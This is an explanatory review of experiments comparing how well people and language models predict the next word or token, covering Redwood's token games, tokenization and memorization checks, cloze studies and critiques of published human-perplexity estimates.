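Shlegeris and colleagues looked into several ways the game might have been unfair to players. One was that the website didn't let them type line breaks or the partial characters into which the tokenizer splits some unusual symbols. The actual token was one of these in 6.3% of the questions, which the researchers excluded. Counting those questions as misses would have lowered the human score from 29% to about 27%.

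Memorization was a more serious worry, because a model that had seen a page in training might recall it instead of predicting it. GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text that may contain some of the pages used in the game. To test for memorization, the researchers measured each model's accuracy on the first 256 tokens of 1,024 random passages from the Pile, both for passages in its training data and for passages held out of it.

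| Model | Accuracy on training passages | Accuracy on held-back passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-J-6B | 57.9% | 58.0% |

Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.9 points, so the models did not do measurably better on text they had trained on, and memorization is unlikely to have given them much of an advantage in the game. However, the check used average passages from the Pile, and widely shared web pages that appear many times in the training data are easier to memorize. It also did not include GPT-3, whose training data included a larger collection of the same kind of pages as OpenWebText. Neither gap matters much for GPT-Neo-125M, which is too small to have stored more than a tiny part of the Pile word for word.

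The game used GPT-2's tokenizer, and the players had not studied how it splits uncommon words. A player who was sure that the next word was the surname Kowalczyk still had to guess whether its first token was "K", "Kow" or "Kowal". The site prevented players from entering strings that weren't tokens, but it didn't show which of several valid tokens was correct. A language model doesn't have this problem because it is trained only on text split this way.

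Shlegeris and colleagues therefore rescored people and models on whole words only. They kept a token if it consisted of a space followed only by letters and the next token also began with a space. In the sentence "The kettle began to whistle.", the tokens "kettle", "began" and "to" pass this filter. "The" fails because no space comes before it, "whistle" fails because a full stop follows it, and the full stop fails because it isn't a word. The filter kept 62% of tokens in the whole data set.

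On these tokens, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. A narrower gap on 62% of the tokens means a much wider one on the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that a model leads by 27 points overall, as GPT-3 did, and by 15 points on whole words. Its lead on the remaining 38% of tokens must then be

$$\frac{27-0.62\times15}{0.38}\approx47\ \text{points}$$

A large share of the models' lead in the game thus came from word fragments, punctuation, and words just before punctuation. Part of this lead came from knowing the tokenizer, not from understanding English. One of the researchers later said that tokenization was a big reason for the players' low scores and that the 2022 version had slightly overstated its results. The researcher was still confident that people do much worse than even the smallest models used in practice to generate text.

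However, the filter doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. It also removes many rare names, which usually take several tokens and which models know better than people do. Players may also have been biased toward guessing single-word tokens, which would help them on the tokens that the filter keeps. The filter makes the comparison fairer to people on spelling but hides some of the models' advantage in knowledge, and the data don't show how much each effect narrows the gap.

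### Whole words, from the 1990s to GPT-2

Experiments in which people guess whole words avoid the problem of tokens, and they predate the models that made it a problem. In *A Comparison of Human and Statistical Language Model Performance Using Missing-Word Tests*, Owens and colleagues (1997) removed a word from a short fragment of text and asked people for a ranked list of words that might fill the gap. An n-gram model, which estimates probabilities by counting how often short sequences of words occur in a large body of text, did the same task. The eight participants' first choices were right 26% of the time, according to Shlegeris and colleagues. The model came close, even though on average it could use at most half of the available context. People did better than the model when the missing word was a content word, which is a word that carries meaning of its own, such as a noun or verb.

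The 26% does not measure next-word prediction, because people could see the words on both sides of the gap. The Belfast group's larger experiment, reported in *A Missing-Word Test Comparison of Human and Statistical Language Model Performance* (Owens, Krüger and colleagues, 1999), used 200 extracts from three months of the *Times* and *Sunday Times* and 200 from transcripts of telephone enquiries about train times. Each extract had three tests, one showing only the words before the gap, one only the words after it, and one both. Forty-eight native English speakers did 50 tests each, so two people completed each test.

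Each test began with two words of context. If the person guessed wrong, the context grew to four words, then six, then eight, then the rest of the sentence, and finally one more sentence. The table gives the share of missing words guessed correctly from the preceding words alone.

| Preceding context | People, newspapers | Model, newspapers | People, train enquiries | Model, train enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
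| 2 words | 5% | 16% | 10.5% | 24% |
| 4 words | 13% | 17% | 20% | 26% |
| 6 words | 16.5% | 17% | 26% | 26% |
| 8 words | 19% | 17% | 30% | 26% |
| Start of sentence | 22.5% | 17% | 33% | 26% |
| One more sentence | 25% | 17% | 35.5% | 26% |

The model was more accurate than people when the context was short, but people overtook it at about six words. The model stopped improving at four words because longer sequences hardly ever recur in the text it has counted, while people kept improving with context from more than a sentence away. People's advantage twenty-five years ago therefore came from using long contexts, and it has largely disappeared because modern language models use them too.

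The human scores in the table are also cumulative, which inflates them. Someone who failed at two words guessed again at four, knowing that the first guess was wrong, and had made up to six guesses by the last row. Only the two-word row contains single guesses, and the model led there by 11 points on newspapers and 13.5 on train enquiries. However, the model had been trained on all the remaining text of the same two collections, so it had learned how callers to British Rail talk. People reached 25% on newspapers, close to the 29% in the Redwood game, but they might have scored lower with a single guess and the full context.

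When people could see the words on both sides of a gap, they guessed the missing word correctly 49% of the time in newspapers and 63% of the time in train enquiries. Seeing the words after the gap helps a great deal, so fill-in-the-gap scores are not comparable with next-word scores.

### One person or fifty

Shlegeris and colleagues considered a Princeton neuroscience experiment the closest parallel to their own. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) transcribed a 30-minute story of about 5,100 words from the podcast *This American Life* and had people guess it word by word. They recruited 300 people on Mechanical Turk and paid each $10. They divided the story into six segments and gave each to a different group of 50. Groups with later segments first listened to the story up to that point. While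 guessing, participants saw only the last ten words on the screen, whereas GPT-2 could use up to 1,024 preceding tokens.

On average, people guessed 28% of the words correctly, compared with 36% for GPT-2 and 6% for always guessing "the". The 28% is the average person's score, because Goldstein and colleagues calculated the share of the 50 people who guessed each word and then averaged these shares over the whole story. Shlegeris and colleagues mistakenly describe it as the accuracy of an "ensemble" of 50 people.

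The most common guess among the 50 people did much better. Goldstein and colleagues compared it with GPT-2's top guess on every word.

| | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most common human guess right | 27.6% | 9.2% |
| Most common human guess wrong | 8.4% | 54.7% |

The row and column totals show that the group was right on 36.8% of words and GPT-2 on 36.0%. The difference is about 40 words in the whole story, which could be due to chance. So GPT-2 did about as well as a vote of fifty people, and 8 percentage points better than the average person.

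A vote wins because people disagree. Let $h(w)$ be the share of people who guess $w$ in a given context. The average person is then right with probability

$$\sum_w h(w)\,p(w)\;\le\;\max_w p(w)$$

and the two sides are equal only if everyone picks a most probable word. Suppose that after "She poured herself a cup of" the true probabilities are 50% for "coffee" and 30% for "tea", and that 60% of people say "coffee" and 40% say "tea". The average person is right 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3), but the vote always goes to "coffee" and is right 50% of the time. Individual slips and odd associations cancel out in the vote.

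Which human score to use depends on the question. GPT-2's top guess resembles a vote, because it comes from the writing of many people and is the same every time. The average individual score is the right measure of how well one person can predict, and it is lower than GPT-2's. The Redwood game measured only individuals, and its players read different passages, so their guesses can't be combined into a vote. If voting added as much there as it did in the podcast experiment, about 9 points, the players would have reached roughly 38%, still far behind GPT-3 and behind the 48% that GPT-Neo-125M scored on a different but similar collection of text.

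In the podcast study, people and GPT-2 also largely found the same words easy. Their top guesses matched 49.1% of the time, and when more than 40% of people agreed on a word, it was right over 95% of the time. The 8-point gap between GPT-2 and the average person is much smaller than the gap in the Redwood game, probably in part because GPT-2 is much weaker than GPT-3 and because scoring whole words removes the players' trouble with fragments and punctuation.

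### Words on which people win

Botch and Finn (2024), in *Humans Diverge from Language Models When Predicting Spoken Language*, found the opposite. One group of 150 people listened to a story from *The Moth*, a podcast of people telling true stories on stage, and another 150 read the transcript one word at a time at the speed of the recording. The story stopped at certain points, and the participants guessed the next word. Nine models, including GPT-2, its largest version GPT2-XL, and the newer open models Llama 2 and Mistral, guessed the same words from the previous 100 words. Both listeners and readers were more accurate than every model, and their wrong guesses were closer in meaning to the actual word than the models' wrong guesses were.

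Participants guessed about 13% of the words in the story. Botch and Finn excluded names and function words such as "the" and "of" because they were interested in words that depend on the story. They sorted the remaining words into four groups, according to whether GPT2-XL was confident or uncertain and whether its guesses were close to the actual word or far from it. They then drew words from each group in proportion to its size, with at least ten words between one tested word and the next.

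Leaving out function words and names removes much of what models are good at. Owens and colleagues had already found that people did better than their n-gram model on content words, and the same pattern holds here for far stronger models. People also had more context. They had followed the story from the beginning, while the models saw 100 words, which is enough to continue most sentences but doesn't cover what the storyteller did ten minutes earlier. Botch and Finn's results show that people can beat models like Llama 2 on some words under some conditions, but a model given the whole story might have done better.

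The human score may also be a group's score. Botch and Finn compare the models with the "top-1 prediction" of people, which seems to mean the most common answer among the participants who guessed a given word. In the podcast experiment, scoring people this way raised the human score by about 9 points, enough to turn a clear loss to the model into a tie.

The readers' lead over the model is less certain than the listeners'. The short conference version, *Human predictions of spoken language are more accurate* (Botch and Finn, 2024), reports that listeners clearly beat the model (p < 0.001), but that the readers' lead was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). The longer version gives p < 0.001 for all comparisons between people and models. This discrepancy affects the comparison that matters most here, because reading is the condition that matches what a language model does. Listeners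 also hear the storyteller's intonation and pauses, which can hint at what is coming. Botch and Finn adjusted the recording so that the sounds of adjacent words did not overlap, which should have prevented people from hearing the start of the answer.

A larger experiment of the same kind, *Sensory context as a universal principle of language in humans and LLMs* (2025), had 1,500 people predict words in stories, with 500 reading, 500 listening and 500 watching a video of the speaker. People were again more accurate than the language models in all three conditions, and hearing or seeing the speaker improved their guesses. This makes the readers' advantage more credible. It is also compatible with the Redwood result, because predicting selected words in a story told aloud is a different task from predicting every token on a random web page, where many tokens are parts of names, dates, headings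 or boilerplate.

### Practice and unconscious prediction

When Shlegeris and colleagues first posted their results, several commenters objected that the game was unfair to humans. One compared it with Go, where calling a program superhuman means comparing it with professionals who trained for years and are the best of a very large number of players. The people in the token game had a few hours of practice at most and were not selected for talent.

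Shlegeris and colleagues accept part of this. Their revised paper says that some people may be able to beat medium-sized models, such as GPT-2-small or GPT-Neo-1.3B, with enough practice, but that even the best people are very unlikely to beat much larger ones. Nobody has tested either claim, since no one has trained for the game as people train for chess or Scrabble. Players could learn how the tokenizer splits words, for example, and how often stock phrases appear on web pages. Botch and Finn's participants, who were also beginners, did well on content words, which suggests that much of the room for improvement is in other tokens.

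Another objection was that the game doesn't measure what the brain predicts. A language model receives text directly and outputs probabilities, while a person has to read the screen, turn a vague expectation into a definite word, work out how the tokenizer would represent it and type it in. One commenter argued that the brain constantly predicts language below the level of awareness, and that a typed guess is a poor report of those predictions. The commenter thought people were probably somewhere between equal to and much better than the language models of the time at next-token prediction, because people were far better at reading, writing and mathematics, skills that supposedly grow out of prediction.

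In reply, another commenter compared language models with calculators. A calculator's advantage at arithmetic is real even though it receives numbers through buttons and a person has to read them. In practice, what matters is which system predicts better when each uses the interface that suits it. This is a good answer to the question of what models can do, but it doesn't address the claim about the brain.

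Shlegeris and colleagues point out that GPT-2 predicts web text better than people do, even though people write more coherently. Skill at writing is therefore not a reliable guide to accuracy at prediction.

There is direct evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words even when people are only listening. Goldstein and colleagues also recorded brain activity in nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, while they listened to the podcast. Using numerical representations of each word's meaning, the researchers could partly predict the electrical activity that occurred in language areas up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 guessed wrong, the activity before the word fitted GPT-2's guess, and the activity afterwards fitted the word the patient actually heard. So the patients' brains seem to have made predictions similar to GPT-2's. But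 the recordings don't show how often the brain's predictions were right, so we can't tell whether they were more accurate than the typed guesses, 28% of which were correct.

Reading times offer another way to study prediction without asking people to guess, because the time they spend on a word reflects how much they expected it, whether or not they could have named it in advance. If readers' unconscious predictions were as good as those of the best models, the best models should explain reading times best. Oh and Linzen (2026) review the evidence in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* and find that, until about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. Among stronger models the relationship has reversed, because many words are more predictable to them than to readers. Oh and Linzen see the same pattern in two collections of data,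 one in which people pressed a key to reveal each word and one in which a device tracked their eye movements.

This is evidence against the idea that people predict as well as a large model but can't express it. It isn't conclusive, because reading times also depend on factors like the effort of working out a complicated sentence, and a model could fit them badly for that reason. Oh and Linzen call the evidence on why the mismatch arises observational and preliminary. Still, reading times don't involve typing, a tokenizer or a scoring rule, and like the guessing games, they suggest that people predict less well than large models.

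### What a fairer test would need

All the models in the Redwood game date from 2021 or earlier, and the newest models that Botch and Finn name are from 2023. No published experiment seems to have had both people and a leading model from 2025 or 2026 guess the next word or token of ordinary text. The Ukrainian letter game used a 2025 model, but it compared log loss. Oh and Linzen write that current models predict the next word much better than readers can, and call for new experiments with people, mainly to measure how memory and knowledge affect reading. Newer models would very likely widen the gap on web text. The outcome is harder to predict for content words in stories, where people did better than the 2023 models.

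Such an experiment should ask for words instead of tokens and score the model on words too, because the model's top token may not begin its most probable word. Suppose a model gives 30% to the fragment "un", which could begin "unhappy", "unable" and many other words, and 20% to the complete word "not". The top token is "un", but if no word beginning with "un" has more than 10%, the most probable word is "not". To find the most probable word, the experimenter multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens in each candidate word, including the probability that the word ends there, and picks the candidate with the highest product.

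People and models should also see the same context, including punctuation and capital letters. The text should be newer than the model's training data, as it was in the Ukrainian experiment, so that memorization can't matter. The sample should include every word, with separate scores for function words, content words and names, because existing experiments suggest the answer differs between them. The results should include both the average person's score and the group's vote, since in the podcast experiment people lost to GPT-2 by one measure and tied with it by the other.

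The hardest requirement to meet is skilled players. They would need training in the task, pay that depends on accuracy, and enough guesses to separate skill from luck. At a true accuracy of 30%, a player must make about 2,000 guesses to bring the standard error down to 1 percentage point. At the pace of the most persistent Redwood players, that would take each person 20 hours, not including practice.

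## Estimating human perplexity

Comparing people and models by perplexity instead of top-1 accuracy requires probabilities from both. Two figures circulating before the Redwood study seemed to put people ahead of the best language models, but neither came from asking people for probabilities.

### A perplexity of 12

In 2020 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a presentation on GPT-3 that listed perplexities of 35.8 for GPT-2, 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for people. The model scores are per word on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of mostly newspaper text, while the 12 comes from a 2017 paper by Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues and refers to the One Billion Word Benchmark. This mismatch matters little, since GPT-2 scores about 42 on that benchmark, but the method Shen's team used to arrive at the 12 is a much bigger problem.

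As Shlegeris and colleagues describe it, the team asked people to rate sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"), and divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s to get a score for human likeness. They scored sentences from several language models with known perplexities, as well as sentences written by people. Then they fitted a cubic curve relating the models' scores to their perplexities, and extended it to the score of the human sentences to estimate human perplexity. The best model in the fit was a small recurrent network, so they had to extrapolate far beyond the data.

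Cubic curves are unreliable outside the range of the data. For example, $y=x$ and $y=x+0.05(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ differ by less than 0.02 between 1 and 3, so both could fit noisy data in that range about equally well. At $x=8$, the first gives 8 and the second gives 18.5. The human score was also sensitive to rating mistakes. One online commenter noted that raters called one human sentence clearly inhuman for every eight they called clearly human. If they had made no such mistakes, calculating the score would have required dividing by zero.

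Even with a perfect fit, the estimate of 12 would not measure human prediction, because the raters judged finished sentences rather than predicting words. It estimates how low a model's perplexity would have to be for its sentences to look as human as those written by people. It is also implausibly low as a reader's score. A perplexity of 12 per word is 3.58 bits, or about 0.67 bits per character at 5.3 characters per word, whereas the best of Cover and King's bettors scored 1.29 bits per character.

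### The LAMBADA figure

The other figure appears in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2. Its results table lists human scores as "unknown" for ordinary text such as the Penn Treebank and Wikipedia articles. For LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage from a novel, it lists a human perplexity of "~1–2" and a human accuracy of "95%+", compared with 8.6 and 63% for GPT-2. OpenAI cited no source for the human perplexity, and Shlegeris and colleagues think it was an educated guess based on how the test was made.

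Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, wanted passages whose last word is easy to guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. They first discarded every passage in which any of four simple language models gave the last word a probability of 0.00175 or more, then showed the rest to people online. One person guessed the word from the whole passage, and if the guess was right, a second person tried. If that guess was also right, up to ten more people tried with only the last sentence, and the passage was kept only if all of them failed. About one passage in 25 was kept, which left 10,022.

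The selection favors people because it removes both passages that models found easy and passages that people found hard. It also changes the kind of word being predicted. Names make up 48% of the answers, and more than 80% of the answers appear earlier in the passage, compared with under 15% before people filtered the passages. A score on this test therefore can't be used in place of a score on ordinary text.

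The 95% is doubtful even for LAMBADA. The first person failed on 84–86% of the passages, so the success rate was about 15%. The second person's failures removed another 6–7% of the original passages. Of the passages that the first person got right, the second therefore got about

$$\frac{15-6.5}{15}\approx57\%$$

A third person would presumably do better than 57%, since passages solved by two people are easier than passages solved by one. But a rate of 95% would mean almost every surviving passage was obvious to almost everyone. Paperno and colleagues describe the passages that passed the first step as a mix, from obvious ones to hard ones that an able or lucky person had guessed.

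The perplexity depends heavily on this rate. Suppose someone gives 95% to their best guess, spreads the other 5% evenly over 1,000 words, and is right 95% of the time. Their perplexity is 1.7, which is within OpenAI's range. If their confidence and success rate are both 70%, it is about 15. GPT-3 later scored 3.0 on LAMBADA, and after seeing a few examples it scored 1.92, which is within the range OpenAI gave for people.

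### Rebuilding a probability from odds

In its second experiment, Redwood tried to measure human perplexity on ordinary web text. The researchers had people compare two candidate tokens at a time instead of asking them for 50,000 probabilities. Each player saw the beginning of a web page, up to 120 tokens long, along with the actual next token and a decoy that GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) had generated for the same context. The player said how likely the left token was to be the real one, choosing from eleven answers: 99%, 90%, 80% and so on down to 10%, and 1%.

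One example in the paper is a news story from Maggie Valley, North Carolina, that breaks off after "The marketing director for the". The two candidates are "Prairie" and "Hay". "Hay" is probably correct because Maggie Valley is in Haywood County, but a player would need to know that and realize that "Hay" can be the start of a longer name.

Let $h(x)$ be the player's probability for token $x$ in this context, and let $y$ be the actual next token. The answer to a question gives the ratio $r(x,y)=h(x)/h(y)$. For example, a player who gives the decoy a 20% chance and the real token 80% has a ratio of 0.25. The probabilities of all tokens add up to one, so the ratios are enough to recover the probability of the actual token:

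$$h(y)=\frac{h(y)}{\sum_x h(x)}=\frac{1}{\sum_x r(x,y)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, "door", "window", "wall" and "table", and the actual token is "door". A player thinks "window" is half as likely as "door", and "wall" and "table" are each a quarter as likely. The ratios are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 2, so the player's probability for "door" is 1/2, or 0.5, though the player never had to state it.

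With a real vocabulary, the sum would take about 50,000 questions for each token of text. Most of the terms are tiny, though, because most tokens make no sense in any given position. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a way of estimating a sum from a few terms by drawing the important ones more often and giving them less weight to compensate. If GPT-2 small gives token $x$ the probability $g(x)$, and decoys are drawn with these probabilities, then the average of $r(x,y)/g(x)$ over many decoys equals the full sum:

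$$\sum_x g(x)\,\frac{r(x,y)}{g(x)}=\sum_x r(x,y)$$

In the four-token example, with invented probabilities for GPT-2 small:

| Decoy | Ratio to "door" | GPT-2's probability | Ratio ÷ probability | Multiplied by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| window | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| wall | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| table | 0.25 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Average over draws | | | 2 | 0.8 |

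To reduce noise, Shlegeris and colleagues also multiplied each term by $g(y)$, GPT-2's probability for the actual token, as the last column shows. The average is then $g(y)/h(y)$, here 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Its base-2 logarithm, −0.32 bits in the example, is the player's surprisal minus GPT-2's. GPT-2's surprisal for "door" is 1.32 bits, so the player's is 1 bit, which matches a probability of 0.5. If the player and GPT-2 agreed about every token, every term would be exactly 1 whichever decoys came up, so the noise comes only from their disagreements.

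The human log loss is the average of the differences over all tested tokens plus GPT-2's known log loss, and exponentiating it gives the human perplexity.

### Paying players to ignore the decoy's source

Using GPT-2 to generate the decoys causes a problem, because a player can take their source into account. Suppose a player gives "blue" a 40% chance of coming next and "gray" 10%, and believes that GPT-2 would give the same probabilities. The experimenter wants the player to answer 80% for "blue", reflecting the four-to-one odds. But the pair could have come up either because "blue" is real and GPT-2 produced "gray", with probability 0.4 × 0.1, or because "gray" is real and GPT-2 produced "blue", with probability 0.1 × 0.4. These probabilities are equal, so the player should give "blue" a 50% chance of being real. A player who thought GPT-2's text was indistinguishable from real text would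 answer 50% every time, and the answers would contain no information about the text.

Shlegeris and colleagues dealt with this through the scoring. If the real token turned out to be $x$, the player got points in proportion to $g(x)\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the player gave to $x$. If it was $y$, the player got points in proportion to $g(y)\log(1-p)$. Since $x$ is real with a probability proportional to $h(x)g(y)$, and $y$ with a probability proportional to $h(y)g(x)$, the expected score is proportional to

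$$g(x)\,g(y)\,\big[\,h(x)\log p+h(y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

GPT-2's probabilities now only multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect which answer is best. The maximum is at

$$p=\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+h(y)}$$

which is 80% in the example. In practice, the team shifted and scaled the scores so that an answer of 50% always earned zero. They also told players not to overthink the rule and to play as if the decoy were a token picked uniformly at random.

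### What the experiment found

Fifty-four people took part, again Redwood staff and members of the same Facebook group. Participants earned $15 for 120 questions, which took about half an hour, or 15 seconds a question. Nineteen people completed a set of 40 questions, each from a different text, and eleven completed a set of 80 questions from eight texts. These sets gave 19 × 40 + 11 × 80 = 1,640 comparisons, covering 120 pairs of a context and its actual next token. The estimate uses only these completed sets, so at most 30 of the 54 participants contributed to it.

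To make the comparison fair, the team estimated the models' perplexity with the same method and token pairs it used for people, and rounded the models' answers to the eleven options that people had. The models were GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters, and a minimal two-layer model with 14 million parameters that the team trained on web text. The team did not need to estimate perplexity for GPT-2 small because that model had produced the decoys.

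In the team's 2022 blog post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, people did worse than all the language models, even the "toy 2-layer model". The 2022 version of the paper by Shlegeris and colleagues has the same finding, but the conclusions of the 2024 revision are more cautious and refer only to GPT-2 small. The estimate of human perplexity appears only as a point on a chart, so there is no exact value to cite.

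The uncertainty is large because 120 tokens is a small sample. If the surprisal of single tokens has a standard deviation of 3 bits, which is plausible, the standard error of the average is about 0.27 bits. Two standard errors either way give a perplexity range of about two thirds to one and a half times the estimate. The real uncertainty is larger still, because the eighty tokens from only eight texts are not independent of each other. The team also repeated the calculation 100 times, each time leaving out a random half of the players. Human perplexity stayed above the models', so the result doesn't depend on a few bad players. Leaving out players doesn't test whether the result would hold for other texts.

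Scores from individual games were very noisy. One player reported scoring 747 points on the 40-question set, compared with −55 for the two-layer model, 755 for GPT-2 small and 866 for GPT-2 medium. Another player scored 175 in a game where the two-layer model scored 921, almost a thousand points more than in the first game. Because the points are weighted by GPT-2's probabilities, a few questions can determine the total.

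### Where the estimate could be wrong

The calculation treats all players as having the same probabilities, because it combines answers that different people gave about the same token. The team called this assumption dubious. When players disagree, it makes the group look worse than its members. Suppose that half the players give the actual token a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. Their average surprisal is 1.74 bits. But the method averages the sums of ratios, which are 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, and so gets 5.56, or 2.47 bits. In general, for players with probabilities $h_1,\dots,h_K$ for the actual token,

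$$\log_2\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{h_k}\Big)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\log_2\frac{1}{h_k}$$

because the logarithm is concave. Averaging the players' probabilities first would have given 0.5, or just 1 bit. In the podcast experiment, combining many people's guesses raised the human score, but the way this method combines answers lowers it.

The method also relies on players following the scoring rule, and some told the team that they found the rule hard to understand. One player complained of getting only 2 points for a correct answer of 99%, and assumed that the model had found the token obvious too. But under the published formula, such a low score means that GPT-2 had given the token a probability of two or three in a thousand. A player who ignored the instructions and answered 50% whenever the decoy looked convincing would get a very high perplexity. If all the ratios are 1, the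 full sum is 50,000, as if the player thought every token in the vocabulary was equally likely.

The points may not have mattered much to players, since they were paid a flat $15. The scoring also gave the least weight to tokens to which GPT-2 gave a low probability, which matter most for log loss. A correct answer about a token with a probability of 0.001 earned 1/400 as many points as one about a token with a probability of 0.4.

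The small number of decoys biases the estimate the other way, making people look better at prediction than they are. A decoy that GPT-2 almost never produces but that the player finds plausible adds a huge term to the average, because the denominator of its ratio is a tiny probability. About ten decoys per token usually include no such case, so the average and the human log loss come out too low. To measure this bias, the team estimated the log loss of the two-layer model and GPT-2 medium, whose true values they could compute, on 1,000 contexts. With about 40 decoys per context, the estimate was at most 0.5 bits too low, even for the two-layer model, whose true log loss differed from GPT-2 small's by 1.3 bits.

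The human data had only about a quarter as many decoys per token, so the bias for people may well exceed 0.5 bits. The bias is also larger for predictors that differ more from GPT-2 small, and people probably differ from GPT-2 small more than GPT-2 medium does. Correcting for the bias would therefore most likely widen the gap between people and GPT-2 medium.

Players also had the advantage of always seeing the actual token on the screen, so they only had to recognize it, whereas in the top-1 game they had to think of it themselves. Tokenization still caused players some trouble, as the "Hay" example shows. But when Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the 84 of the 120 cases in which the actual token looked like a whole word, their conclusions stayed the same.

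### Coarse answers and poor calibration

The lowest answer that players could give was 1%, which corresponds to a ratio of 1/99. This is far too high for most of the vocabulary, since after "The marketing director for the" a token such as "seventeen" is thousands of times less likely than a sensible one. If a player had to compare the actual token with every other token and answered 1% each time, the sum of ratios would be

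$$1+\frac{49{,}999}{99}\approx506$$

Even a perfect predictor could then never get a probability above 1/506 for the actual token, or a perplexity below 506. The actual effect is much smaller with ten decoys drawn from GPT-2, because most of these absurd tokens never come up. But collecting more answers wouldn't fix the estimate, because the limit on the answers would push the human perplexity higher as the number of decoys grew.

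Rounding the models' answers to the same eleven options limits them in the same way, so coarse answers alone can't explain why people did worse than the rounded models. Coarser rounding, to five options and then to three, raised the models' perplexity significantly but hardly changed human perplexity, probably because people's fine distinctions, such as the one between 99% and 90%, contained little information, unlike the models'.

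This is a problem of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated events happen. Suppose the actual token has ten serious rivals, and the evidence justifies 99% for the actual token against each of them. The inferred probability for the actual token is then

$$\frac{1}{1+10\times\frac{1}{99}}\approx0.91$$

A cautious player who answers 90% each time has a ratio of 1/9 instead, and the inferred probability falls to 0.47. The surprisal rises from 0.14 bits to 1.08, even though the player picked the right token every time. For the player who scored 747, most of the difficulty was in deciding how confident to be, not in telling which token was more likely, and the biggest losses to the models came from confusing 99% with 90%.

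As in the betting game, a person's log loss therefore depends on their skill with odds as well as their knowledge of the text. Models train directly on log loss, so they get feedback on their probabilities at every token, while the players had half an hour. The same player said that a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting events) with poor language skills would probably beat a person with excellent language skills and average calibration at this game.

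Calibration is part of next-token prediction, since misjudging how sure to be makes predictions worse. But a researcher who wants to measure how much people understand about a text would want to remove the effect of calibration. One way is to use half of the answers to learn how a group's stated probabilities relate to how often it is right, for instance that "90%" from these players usually means 97%, and then to correct the other half before calculating the log loss. The remaining gap between people and models would reflect knowledge more than skill at stating probabilities.

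### The mismatch with Shannon's range

In the blog post, the team noted that their estimate did not fit Shannon's famous result. His bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character correspond to a perplexity of about 7 to 60 per token, at the 4.5 characters per token of the team's texts. The team's figure was presumably above 60, since they gave reasons it might be too high. They suggested that poor calibration and the eleven options had inflated it, and that the Jefferson biography Shannon used is a different kind of text from web pages. They also suggested that Shannon's subjects, who according to the post were his wife, Mary Shannon, and the engineer Bernard Oliver, may have been more able or more practiced.

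A commenter pointed out that a reader's perplexity can also lie outside Shannon's range without contradicting him, because his bounds apply to the entropy of English. The team replied that Shannon used people in place of the ideal predictor, so the bounds are still informative about people. This is true of the upper bound, but his subjects had an advantage over the Redwood players, who had to supply their own probabilities. Shannon's subjects only had to guess, and he calculated the probabilities afterwards, so these were calibrated by construction.

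Cover and King's bettors, who also had to supply their own probabilities, are the better comparison. Their scores of 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character convert to perplexities of about 56 to 375 per token, and the average of 1.59 to about 143. After the commenter mentioned this experiment, the team added a note to the post saying that their estimate was consistent with measurements made after Shannon's. GPT-Neo-125M, the smallest model in the top-1 game, had a perplexity of about 29 ± 11 on held-out passages of the Pile, but the bettors were predicting a different text and had much more context.

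## Cloze tests compared with model probabilities

A cloze test measures word probabilities without bets or decoys: each member of a group fills in a missing word, and the share who gave a particular word is its cloze probability. Wilson Taylor introduced the test in 1953 to measure readability and named it after closure, the Gestalt psychologists' term for people's tendency to see an incomplete shape as complete. Taylor deleted words from the middle of passages, but psychologists who study language now usually show only the words before the gap, which makes the test a next-word prediction task.

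Researchers can use cloze answers to measure how accurately readers predict the author's next word, and how closely a model's probabilities match the shares of readers who gave each word. A model can predict text well without matching readers' answers. Smith and Levy (2011), in *Cloze but no cigar*, asked students to continue the words "After a cup of". In a trillion words of web text, the next word is "coffee" 39.6% of the time and "tea" 39.1% of the time, but 28% of the students wrote "coffee" and 61% wrote "tea". A model with the web's exact probabilities would predict web text as well as possible, but its probability for "tea" would be 22 percentage points below the students' share.

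### How often readers give the actual word

When it was published, the Provo Corpus was the largest source of cloze answers for every word of connected English prose. Luke and Christianson (2017) took 55 passages of about 50 words from news sites, popular science magazines and fiction, and recruited 470 people at Brigham Young University, who each worked through five passages for course credit. The screen showed the first word of a passage and the instruction "Please type the word that you think will come next", then the first two words, then the first three, and so on to the end. Each word got between 19 and 43 answers, with an average of 40. Luke and Christianson count 2,689 words, while *Clozing the Gap* gives 2,746 for the same passages, probably because the higher figure includes the first word of each passage, which nobody had to guess.

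The results appear in Luke and Christianson (2016), in *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*.

| Word class | Number of words | Average share of readers who gave the actual word | Actual word was the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 682 | 17% | 26% |
| Verbs | 502 | 16% | 28% |
| Adjectives | 227 | 7% | 9% |
| Adverbs | 169 | 13% | 19% |
| Prepositions | 287 | 38% | 46% |
| Pronouns | 109 | 28% | 35% |
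| Conjunctions | 196 | 26% | 40% |
| Determiners | 364 | 28% | 40% |

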